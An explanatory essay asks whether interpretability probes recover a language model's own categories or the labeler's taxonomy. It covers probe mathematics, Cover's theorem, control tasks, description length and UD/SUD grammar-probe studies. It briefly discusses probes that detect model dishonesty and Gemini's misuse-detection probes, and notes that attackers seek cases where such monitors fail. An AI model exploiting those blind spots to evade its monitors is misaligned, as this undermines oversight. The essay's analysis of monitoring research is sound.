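# Do concept probes recover a model's own categories or the labeler's taxonomy?

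## What a concept probe measures and where its labels come from

A concept probe is a small classifier that detects a property people have named, such as "subject of the verb" or "deceptive", from the internal state of a neural network. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes the basic method, which it applied to a program that plays the board game Hex. Researchers label examples for the presence or absence of a concept, collect the network's activations for each one, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces the method to papers from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Google has since deployed probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind them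 in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

The concept a probe tests for comes from whoever wrote the labels, and a classifier can predict those labels for several reasons. A working probe is therefore not enough to show that the network has the concept.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model used in several probe papers, has 80 layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It usually has thousands of entries, and a single entry may not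 mean anything to a person.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, trace how a model processes the prompt "New Orleans is in". At each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's activation separately. The activation for "Orleans" therefore includes information from "New", and the activation for the final "in" must include the information needed to predict the next word, which a good model will predict to be "Louisiana". This is why a probe can often read a property of a whole sentence from its last token's activation.

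### Building and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes vegetables from other foods. She collects a few thousand sentences that each mention one food, and labels each sentence 1 if the food is a vegetable and 0 if it isn't. She runs the sentences through the model without changing its parameters and saves the last token's activation at one layer. Then she sets some of the examples aside and fits a logistic regression to the rest. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It trains probes on last-token activations from 80% of the sentences and selects the layer whose probe does best on the other 20%.

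For an activation h, the probe's output is

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that sum. The function σ maps the total to a number p between 0 and 1, the probe's estimate of the chance that the label is 1. In a toy model with two-entry activations, h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1 give a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty averaged over the examples, −log p where the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) where it is 0, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. Geometrically, training adjusts a flat boundary in the space of activations to put the 1s on one side and the 0s on the other. If the resulting boundary separates them and also works on new examples,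 the property is linearly decodable.

The builder also chooses the kind of classifier, the layer, and whether to read the last token, an average over tokens, or every token. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the researchers tuned all three choices for the best scores across several domains. That is sensible engineering, but it means that the labels help to decide where in the model the researcher looks, as well as shaping w and b.

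Probes are commonly scored by accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly at a fixed threshold, often p = 0.5. AUC needs no threshold. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) defines it as the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores three sentences about vegetables at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other sentences at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The vegetable sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (0.4 loses to 0.6), so AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 4/6. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises accuracy to 5/6 but leaves AUC unchanged. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

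The threshold reflects a human judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security at 2.

### Who decides what counts

The larger judgement comes earlier, because researchers must choose a property before they can train a probe. Belinkov counts this requirement among the method's built-in limits because it ties researchers to existing annotated datasets, often in English, and to properties they already suspected were relevant. For example, a probe trained on vegetable labels can only score foods as vegetables or not. If the model actually sorts foods by whether they go with salt, the probe's results won't show it.

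Even "vegetable" has rival definitions. Cooks and botanists agree that an apple is a fruit and a carrot is not, but they disagree about tomatoes, cucumbers and pumpkins. Cooks treat these as vegetables, while botanists classify them as fruits because they develop from the flower and carry the seeds. Cooks also use rhubarb as a fruit in pies, though it is a leaf stalk. Neither group is mistaken, because they use the word for different purposes.

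This disagreement shows up only if the researcher collects examples that the two definitions label differently. If her foods are carrots, spinach, apples and pears, the definitions produce identical labels, and even perfect accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Difficult examples have to come from someone who knows what makes a case difficult. Kramár and colleagues had security experts write and label "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a known software flaw.

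Researchers must also decide what to do with borderline cases, and a common choice is to discard them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o rate each text from 1 (extremely low stakes) to 10 (extremely high), and kept only those with scores of 1–3 or 8–10. This gives clean labels, but they don't constrain where the probe separates high from low stakes in the middle of the scale. The test scores don't check this either, because the researchers filtered their test sets in a similar way.

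Language models like GPT-4o now do much of the labelling for probes, and their instructions vary a lot. McKenzie and colleagues did not define "high-stakes" in their prompt. They told GPT-4o to "use your prior knowledge to make the best judgement" and to return a reason, a score and a confidence rating. By contrast, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes detailed rubrics for a model that grades other models' responses. Each rubric defines the target behaviour, lists what counts as an instance of it, warns against scoring surface wording, and gives a worked example for each of four grades. Its decision rules come in a fixed order and the first one that applies sets the grade, so the order matters when a response satisfies two rules. A detailed rubric makes labels more consistent, but the category still comes from the person who wrote the rubric.

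People can check such a labeler to some extent. McKenzie and colleagues rated 20 samples from each of their evaluation datasets by hand. Pairs of human raters agreed on high versus low stakes 78% of the time, and a rater agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. On a set of prompts for which cultural background often matters, the figures fell to 58% and 75%. GPT-4o looks like a decent stand-in for human opinion where humans agree. But the probe read the activations of a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, and these percentages don't show how that model sorts conversations. McKenzie and colleagues concede that their probes may simply have learned to replicate GPT-4o's interpretation.

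One way to refine the labels is to account for what the probed model believes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) is based on the principle that a probe should detect a property of the model, such as dishonesty, rather than whether a statement is factually correct. Its researchers therefore use prompts to find out what the model believes about each example, and keep only the examples where its knowledge is correct. This improves the labels for dishonesty, since a model that repeats a falsehood it believes is not lying. But the filter also discards cases where the model and the labeler disagree, which are some of the most useful for testing whether the two use the same category.

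### Three readings of a successful probe

Suppose the vegetable probe, trained on a cook's labels, reaches an AUC of 0.98 on held-out sentences. Three different situations would produce that number.

It could be a match. That requires the model to have the same distinction as the cook, with tomatoes grouped with carrots, and to use it, for example when predicting which dishes a text will mention next. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account of when a model's internal state represents something, likewise requires the state to play a causal role in the model's behaviour, as well as to carry information that a probe can extract.

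It could be a derivation. Here the model has no vegetable category. It has features such as sweetness, the course of the meal in which a food usually appears, whether the food carries seeds, and whether it grows underground, and the probe finds a weighted sum of these that reproduces the cook's labels. Train a second probe on the botanist's labels and it can put most of its weight on the seeds and do just as well. Two probes would then succeed on the same activations while contradicting each other about tomatoes. (A model that has read both cookbooks and botany textbooks might have both categories. It might also have neither, and one high score can't settle which.)

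Or it could be an artifact of the data or the probe. Perhaps the vegetable sentences came from recipes and the others from nursery catalogues, and the probe has learned to detect recipes. A confounder is a property like this, which accompanies the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. McKenzie and colleagues looked for confounders in their own synthetic training data and found that a classifier given only word counts could label 88.9% of it correctly, helped by words such as "crisis" for one label and "minor" and "whiskers" for the other. They removed the samples in which such words dominated. With enough weights and few enough foods, a probe can also memorise which words the researcher marked 1, in which case the model contributes little beyond the identity of each word. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which measure how well a probe learns arbitrary labels.

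The border between derivation and artifact is blurry, because every probe does some computing of its own, but in practice the two behave differently on new material. A probe that actually detects recipes fails when the vegetables appear in a nursery catalogue, and one that has memorised a list fails on a food that isn't on it. A derivation should survive both changes and fail only where the features it combines don't occur together in the usual way, as with a very sweet vegetable. Telling a derivation from a match is harder, since both can generalise well. It requires comparing rival labels for the same examples, or changing the activations to reveal what the model uses. Millière separates two ways in which a probe's accuracy can mislead, and both fit this scheme. The probe may recover the property from surface cues, which is an artifact, or the information may be present but unused by the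 model, in which case the second half of a match is missing.

How much a mismatch between the labels and the model's own categories matters depends on the probe's use. Claims about what a model believes or intends require a match. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that an internal state counts as a belief only to the extent that it is accurate, stays coherent when a sentence is rephrased or combined with others, works the same way across subjects, and guides the model's output. They point out that accuracy alone is not enough, because truth probes need training sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and on such sentences "true" coincides with "true and easily verifiable online" and with "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that had learned one of those substitutes would score well on sentences about capital cities but mislead on contested questions, where people would most like to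 know what the model thinks.

A probe used as a filter can meet a lower standard. The probes that Kramár and colleagues study can settle the clear cases with little compute and pass the uncertain ones to a larger language model. To do this, a probe has to rank attacks above harmless requests in the traffic it meets, and a derivation is enough. The labeler's taxonomy is the intended target, because the company wants to enforce its own definition of misuse and doesn't need Gemini to represent misuse the same way. Even an artifact is tolerable as long as it keeps separating attacks from harmless requests, though attackers have a strong incentive to find cases where it fails.

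Grammar is a better starting point than concepts like "deceptive" and "harmful" for telling whether a probe recovers the model's categories or the labeler's, because the rival definitions of those concepts are unsettled. Linguists have annotated large collections of sentences under several sets of explicit written rules. In "She sat on the chair", Universal Dependencies attaches "chair" to "sat" and "on" to "chair", while a near-equivalent scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, attaches "on" to "sat" and "chair" to "on". The labels differ, but the sentence and the model's activations are the same. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on the language model BERT, notes that syntax probes search for the structures in an existing annotation, and that the choice of linguistic formalism affects what they find.

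## What probe accuracy can and cannot prove

An example with only four activations is enough to show how probes for the cook's and the botanist's labels can both be perfectly accurate.

### Fourteen labellings out of sixteen

Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first is 1 if a food is sweet, the second is 1 if it has seeds, and each is 0 otherwise. That allows four activations, at the corners of a square: spinach at (0, 0), sweet potato at (1, 0), tomato at (0, 1) and apple at (1, 1). There are 2^4 = 16 ways to label the corners with 0s and 1s. A linear probe can reproduce a labelling if some straight line has all the 1s on one side and all the 0s on the other.

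Fourteen of the 16 labellings pass. Two give all four foods the same label, so the line can lie outside the square. Eight give one corner a different label from the other three, and a line can cut that corner off. Four give one side of the square one label and the opposite side the other, and a line can run between them. The two labellings that fail give diagonally opposite corners the same label, pairing apple with spinach and tomato with sweet potato.

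The cook's and the botanist's definitions of "vegetable" are both among the 14. The cook counts everything here except the apple as a vegetable, so a line separates the apple's corner from the other three. The botanist classes the apple and the tomato as fruits, and a horizontal line separates them from the other two. A probe reaches 100% accuracy on either set of labels, even though the botanist's labels match an entry the model already has and the cook's combine two entries.

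A general formula gives the same count for any number of points and dimensions. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits it to several earlier authors, though it now usually carries his name. For N points in d dimensions, and a probe with a bias term, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can reproduce is

L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

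where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is 0 when k is larger than n. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. For the square, N = 4 and d = 2, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. With spinach, sweet potato and tomato, a line can reproduce all eight labellings. When the apple is added, an old labelling yields two new ones if a line that reproduces it can also pass through the apple, because nudging that line slightly can put the apple on either side. Otherwise, the old labelling yields only one.

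Seen from the apple's corner, the other foods lie in the order tomato, spinach, sweet potato. A line that pivots on the apple can split this order in one place or not at all. That is the same problem as dividing three points on a line, which has L(3, 1) = 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 solutions. The total is therefore 8 + 6 = 14. In general L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly produces the sum. (Orhan's version has boundaries that pass through the origin. A bias term has the same effect as one extra dimension, as Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain.)

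### From four points to 768 dimensions

When N is at most d + 1, the sum in Cover's formula includes every possible term and equals 2^N, the number of possible labellings. Activations in the smaller of the two original BERT models have 768 entries, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 769 of them, even a random one, if they are in general position. At twice that number, 1,538, it can fit exactly half of the possible labellings. The share falls steeply around this point, from about 99.99% for 1,400 activations to about 0.004% for 1,700.

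A perfect fit to a few hundred training examples is therefore not evidence, so researchers need held-out examples. Cover's report calls a new point ambiguous if one boundary that fits the training labels would put it with the 1s and another would put it with the 0s. In the square, the apple is ambiguous for six of the eight labellings of the other three foods, the same six as in the derivation. Cover found that when the labels are random, a probe needs many training points before a new point is usually unambiguous. With coin-toss labels, accuracy on held-out examples stays near 50% however well the probe fits the training set. If held-out accuracy is high, the labels must vary systematically with the activations.

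But many labellings can do that at once. Suppose our two-entry model reads thousands of sentences about food, and the activations bunch tightly around the four corners. Held-out sentences fall into the same four bunches, so all 14 labellings generalise perfectly. If we leave out the two that give everything the same label, and count a labelling and its reverse as one grouping, there are still six ways to divide the foods in two, all with perfect accuracy and AUC. More sentences of the same kind won't rule out any of these six.

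### Control tasks

A probe can also do well on held-out data by memorizing words when the label depends on the word alone, because the same words appear in the test set. If "chair" is always a noun in the training data, a probe can learn to recognize "chair" from its activation and give the label it memorized. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorize labels like this. It studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, using part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word one of 45 tags such as "singular noun".

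Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned a random part-of-speech tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so "chair" might always count as a past-tense verb. They trained the same kind of probe once on the real tags and once on the random ones, then tested both on unseen sentences. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

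A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could memorise far more. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real tags fell by 0.1 points.

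The network also often mislabelled singular proper names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected proper names and plural endings separately and then combined them. If so, the probe built its own category from two features in the activations, as the cook's probe does in the square.

Selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang measured it for dependency trees, would rank two grammar schemes just as plain accuracy does. They trained probes to find each word's head, the word it attaches to in the tree. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: it attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. These rules don't depend on an annotation scheme, so a researcher comparing Universal Dependencies (UD) with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) would subtract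 practically the same control accuracy from both scores.

High selectivity shows that a probe learns the real labels much more easily than arbitrary labels for the same words. Any other sensible labeling scheme could also pass this test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

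A control task also tests only for the shortcut it was built to imitate, which need not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. At the layers the paper focuses on, the real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, though other shortcuts would need their own controls.

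### The information was already in the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the idea behind control tasks. They ask why researchers should penalise a probe for memorising, when learning words is largely memorisation. In their view a probe estimates mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

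I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The information that an activation R carries about a label T is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A weak probe underestimates this information, so "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) recommends the most accurate probe available, however complex.

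They then prove a result that is awkward for probing in general: a model's activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, as long as different sentences never produce identical activations. The activations can't contain more, because the model computes them from the sentence alone and processing can't add information about the label. The activations can't contain less, because someone with unlimited skill could work back from them to the sentence. The assumption is mild, since two long lists of numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. An encrypted copy of the sentence would also contain the same amount of information about the label.

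If trained annotators can work out a sentence's tree under both of two rival schemes, UD and SUD, from its text, then BERT's activations contain the information for both trees. The same is true of any other model that gives different sentences different activations, including one with random weights.

Pimentel and colleagues tested what probes extract in practice by comparing BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that don't change with context, in 11 languages. For English dependency labels, such as "subject" and "object", the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits. Probes on fastText left 1.00 bit of it and probes on BERT left 0.45. The difference is about 12% of the initial uncertainty, the largest in any of the languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five languages. In Turkish it did worse than fastText, which would be impossible with perfect probes, because a perfect probe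 could identify the word from BERT's activation and look up its fastText vector. Real probes with limited data evidently miss some of the information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they leave open how to measure this.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose Alice has activations and labels, and Bob has only the activations. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice first sends the labels for 0.1% of the data, with no help from a probe. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to compress the next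 block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and a full bit when p is 0.5. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks that roughly double in size, until Bob has all the labels. If t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, the total is

code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label),

where the sum covers every later label. The code is short if the probe learns the rule from few examples.

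Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment using a larger probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 in this table is ELMo's representation of each word before the model uses context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

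At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. A second method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that add more length than they save. At layer 1 this left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two methods largely agree, and their results barely changed with the probe's size or random starting point, whereas the ranking of layers by accuracy sometimes changed from one run to the next.

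Description length is more useful than selectivity for comparing two sensible schemes, because it can separate labels that a probe predicts equally well. But a scheme can have a short code for reasons unrelated to the model, such as having fewer categories or following word order more closely. A fair comparison would also measure each scheme on an untrained model, as Voita and Titov did for seven kinds of linguistic label. Dependency labels took 74 kilobits to encode with the trained ELMo and 106 with a version whose weights above layer 0 were random, although the accuracies were fairly close, at 94.0% and 90.3%. If training shortened the code much more for UD than for SUD, that would be some evidence that it had arranged the activations more conveniently for UD, but not that the model uses this arrangement.

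### Nonsense words

A grammar probe can also be right for reasons that have little to do with grammar. In "the dog chased the ball", someone who knew only what the words mean could guess that "dog" and "ball" go with "chased". Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed most of these clues from meaning. They took English test sentences with UD trees and replaced many of the words with invented ones that look like English and have the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The trees didn't change, so probes that relied only on syntax should have scored as well as before.

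They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the language models BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The structural probe is a linear map that makes distances between activations match distances between words in the syntax tree. The perceptron probe predicts which pairs of words are linked in the tree. The share of correct links the perceptron probe found was on average 15.4 percentage points lower on the nonsense sentences than on ordinary ones, but still 20.4 points higher with BERT than with context-free word vectors.

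Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by the correlation between predicted and actual distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and guesses a typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

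The probes had clearly been using meaning as well as grammar. The results don't show how much grammar the models encode, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't claim that they do. Some of the drop in accuracy on nonsense sentences may come from the probes, which had never seen nonsense words in training. A fairer test would also train them on nonsense sentences, but that would have taken more invented words than the researchers had. Even a perfect score would not have settled the choice between UD and SUD, because a linguist can annotate a nonsense sentence under either scheme.

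### When a decodable property counts as represented

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses them as an example of natural information, which exists wherever one thing varies reliably with another. It argues that a state represents something only if the system's later operations are also sensitive to what the state is about. On this view, a probe could score very well on accuracy, selectivity and code length for a property that the model doesn't represent.

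Many probing studies are vague about which of these they mean. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl observes that the experimental literature regularly says that models represent phrase structures or dependency graphs, while probing maps activations to labels chosen in advance. He argues that it is unclear how to interpret the stronger claim.

In a 2023 paper discussed in *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding tried to make the idea of representation testable. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform some task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies similar criteria to a small network that compares two pairs of items, such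 as faces, and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. One internal variable records whether the second pair match. The network needs this variable to answer correctly, so it meets the first two criteria. If the variable registers a match for two different faces and the network then answers wrongly, it is natural to say that the variable misrepresented them.

Choosing a taxonomy is hard because a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a model is active for both carrots and tomatoes. A cook would say it represents vegetables and is right both times. A botanist could say it represents vegetables and is wrong about tomatoes. Someone else could say it represents "carrot or tomato" and so can't be wrong about either. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has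 to deal with it, and that part of the answer lies in how downstream parts of the system use the state. If later layers use it to predict which foods go into a salad, the cook's reading explains the model's successes. If they use it to answer questions about plant anatomy, the botanist's reading is better, and activating for tomatoes is an error. A probe can't distinguish these cases because it only reads the state. Changing the state and observing what happens downstream is a stronger test.

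Philosophers disagree about what to require beyond use. *Representation in large language models* drops Harding's third criterion, on the grounds that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, this requires one state to be the common cause of the system's behaviour in all cases a rule covers. A category that exists only as a probe's weighted sum of several features would not qualify. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief also go beyond use.

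In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) explores the idea that a set of states can represent a domain because the relations among the states mirror the relations among things in the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. The structural probe tests for this kind of correspondence. But if one linear transformation matches the distances in UD trees and a different one matches those in SUD trees, there are two correspondences, and we still have to ask which one the model uses.

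A model may use more than one set of categories. Categories can be real at different levels of detail, as "food", "vegetable" and "root vegetable" are for people, and a model could use a coarse grouping for one prediction and a fine one for another. It could also use groupings that cut across each other. For example, it might rely on a cook's categories when it continues a recipe and a botanist's when it answers a biology question. Harding's criteria allow for this because they define representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* considers this a drawback because it makes claims about what a model represents much less general.

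I think this reply is right, but it doesn't make every decodable grouping one of the model's own categories. In the square, six groupings are perfectly decodable, and each would need its own evidence that the model uses it. Without that requirement, "the model has this category" would mean only that a line separates the points, which by Cover's formula is true of a great many groupings.

The grammar schemes UD and SUD are near-equivalent, so a program can convert most trees from one to the other. To that extent they may be two notations for the same facts, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the question of which one a model uses may have no answer. Where they differ, as in "sat on the chair", a model's activations could still favour one.

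## The same sentences under two grammar schemes

In a dependency tree, every word attaches to a head except the root, which is usually the main verb. UD and SUD both use such trees and treat subjects and objects the same way, but they treat function words, such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs, differently. This difference alone can change a probe's score by ten points or more.

### Two trees for one sentence

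In "She sat on chairs in rooms", the phrase "in rooms" describes the chairs. UD links content words directly, so "chairs" attaches to "sat", "rooms" attaches to "chairs", and each preposition attaches to the noun after it. SUD makes the prepositions heads, so they come between the content words in the chain of links. In this table, a word's depth is the number of links between it and the root.

| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD | Depth in UD | Depth in SUD |
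|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | sat | sat | 1 | 1 |
| sat | (root) | (root) | 0 | 0 |
| on | chairs | sat | 2 | 1 |
| chairs | sat | on | 1 | 2 |
| in | rooms | chairs | 3 | 3 |
| rooms | chairs | in | 2 | 4 |

Only "She" and the root have the same entry in both schemes. Researchers usually grade a predicted tree by its unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words that have the same head as in the reference tree. A perfect UD tree for this sentence would score 2 out of 6, or 33%, against the SUD reference. The trees are more alike if we ignore the direction of the links, since they then share three of five: "She" with "sat", "on" with "chairs", and "in" with "rooms". They also differ in height, the depth of the deepest word, which is 3 in the UD tree and 4 in the SUD tree.

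The SUD tree for this sentence links each word to the next, so someone who knew no grammar and just joined adjacent words would find all five SUD links but only three of the UD links. Critics of UD often object to its longer links. According to *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026), the linguists Timothy Osborne and Kim Gerdes found in 2019 that converting UD trees to more syntactic ones shortened the average link in nearly all languages.

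UD's designers accepted longer links because they wanted similar trees for different languages. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) compare the English sentence "the dog chased the cat from the room" with the Finnish "koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta". "Huoneesta" means "from the room", and its ending has the same function as "from". UD attaches "room" to "chased" just as it attaches "huoneesta" to "jahtasi", so the two trees match. SUD puts "from" between "chased" and "room", which makes the difference between the languages visible.

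The schemes also differ on auxiliaries. In "has chased", the root is "chased" in UD and "has" in SUD. A smaller difference is in lists such as "apples, pears and plums". UD attaches both later items to "apples", while SUD attaches each later item to the one before it, so "plums" attaches to "pears".

### How the structural probe reads a tree

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019. Its linear map is a matrix, B. For two words with activations h_i and h_j, the probe subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the result by B, squares the entries and adds them up. The target is d(i, j), the number of links on the path between the two words in the reference tree. Training chooses B to minimise, over all sentences,

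distance loss = (1/n²) Σ | d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |,

where n is the number of words in a sentence and the sum covers every pair of them. For example, "sat" and "chairs" are one link apart in UD and two in SUD. If B puts them at a squared distance of 1.4, the error for that pair is 0.4 with UD labels and 0.6 with SUD labels.

Squared distances are useful here because they can match the path lengths in any tree exactly. Suppose the root is at the origin and each link in the tree has its own axis. Each word then sits one unit along the axis of every link between it and the root, and at zero on the other axes. For the UD tree, with the links in the order She–sat, sat–chairs, chairs–on, chairs–rooms, rooms–in, this puts "on" at (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and "in" at (0, 1, 0, 1, 1). The two positions differ by one unit on three axes, so their squared distance is 3, which equals the number of links on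 the path from "on" through "chairs" and "rooms" to "in".

The same method works for the SUD tree. The five words other than the root lie in five independent directions, so a linear map can send each of them anywhere and so turn one arrangement into the other. A single sentence is therefore easy to fit, and the probe is a real test only because one matrix has to work for thousands of sentences, including ones it wasn't fitted to.

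Distances don't tell us which of two linked words is the head. For that, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix, C, to predict each word's depth:

depth loss = (1/n) Σ | depth(i) − ‖C h_i‖² |,

where the sum covers the words of a sentence. In the arrangement above, the squared length of "in" is 3, which is its depth in the UD tree.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, combined the predicted depths and distances into a directed tree. The word with the smallest predicted depth becomes the root. Any other word may attach only to a word with a smaller predicted depth, and the score of each possible link is the negative of the predicted distance between the two words. The Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score. Because links always run from shallower words to deeper ones,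 they can't form a loop, so each word attaches to the shallower word at the smallest predicted distance from it.

A small error in depth can therefore spoil a tree even if the distances are good. Suppose that probes trained on SUD estimate distances of 1.1 between "sat" and "on", 0.9 between "on" and "chairs", and 1.8 between "sat" and "chairs", close to the correct values of 1, 1 and 2. But suppose they estimate depths of 0.1 for "sat", 1.6 for "on" and 1.5 for "chairs", which wrongly makes "chairs" shallower than "on". Then "chairs" can't attach to "on" and has to attach to "sat", while "on" attaches to its nearest shallower word, "chairs". The result is the UD analysis, in which both words have the wrong head by SUD's standard.

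### Thirteen languages and two models

Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether language models fit one scheme better than the other. They trained probes on UD treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their trees, and on SUD conversions of the same treebanks. The treebanks covered 13 languages: Arabic, Basque, Chinese, English, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Swedish and Turkish. The sentences and activations were identical for both schemes, so only the labels changed.

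The two models date from 2018 and are tiny by today's standards. Multilingual BERT has 12 layers, with 768 entries in each activation, and Google trained it on Wikipedia in 104 languages. ELMo has two main layers above its word embeddings, and the researchers used a separate version for each language, trained on 20 million words. They probed every layer and a weighted average of all the layers, with learned weights.

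BERT's trees were much more accurate than ELMo's. The BERT probes reached a UAS of about 79% in some languages, whereas ELMo's best result was 65%, for Hindi. BERT's seventh and eighth layers were the most accurate single layers, but the weighted average usually did better.

Averaged over languages, UD scored higher than SUD from BERT's third layer and ELMo's second layer onward. Its lead in BERT was about 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points in the weighted average, and the difference in the weighted averages was statistically significant for both models. The gap varied widely by language. In the layers where BERT's trees were most accurate, UD led by 10 points or more in Italian and Japanese. Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish tended to score higher with SUD, mostly in BERT's first four and last two layers. In the middle layers SUD's advantage in these languages was small, and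 for Finnish it almost disappeared. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that Basque fits SUD better and that Finnish, Korean and Turkish show no clear preference.

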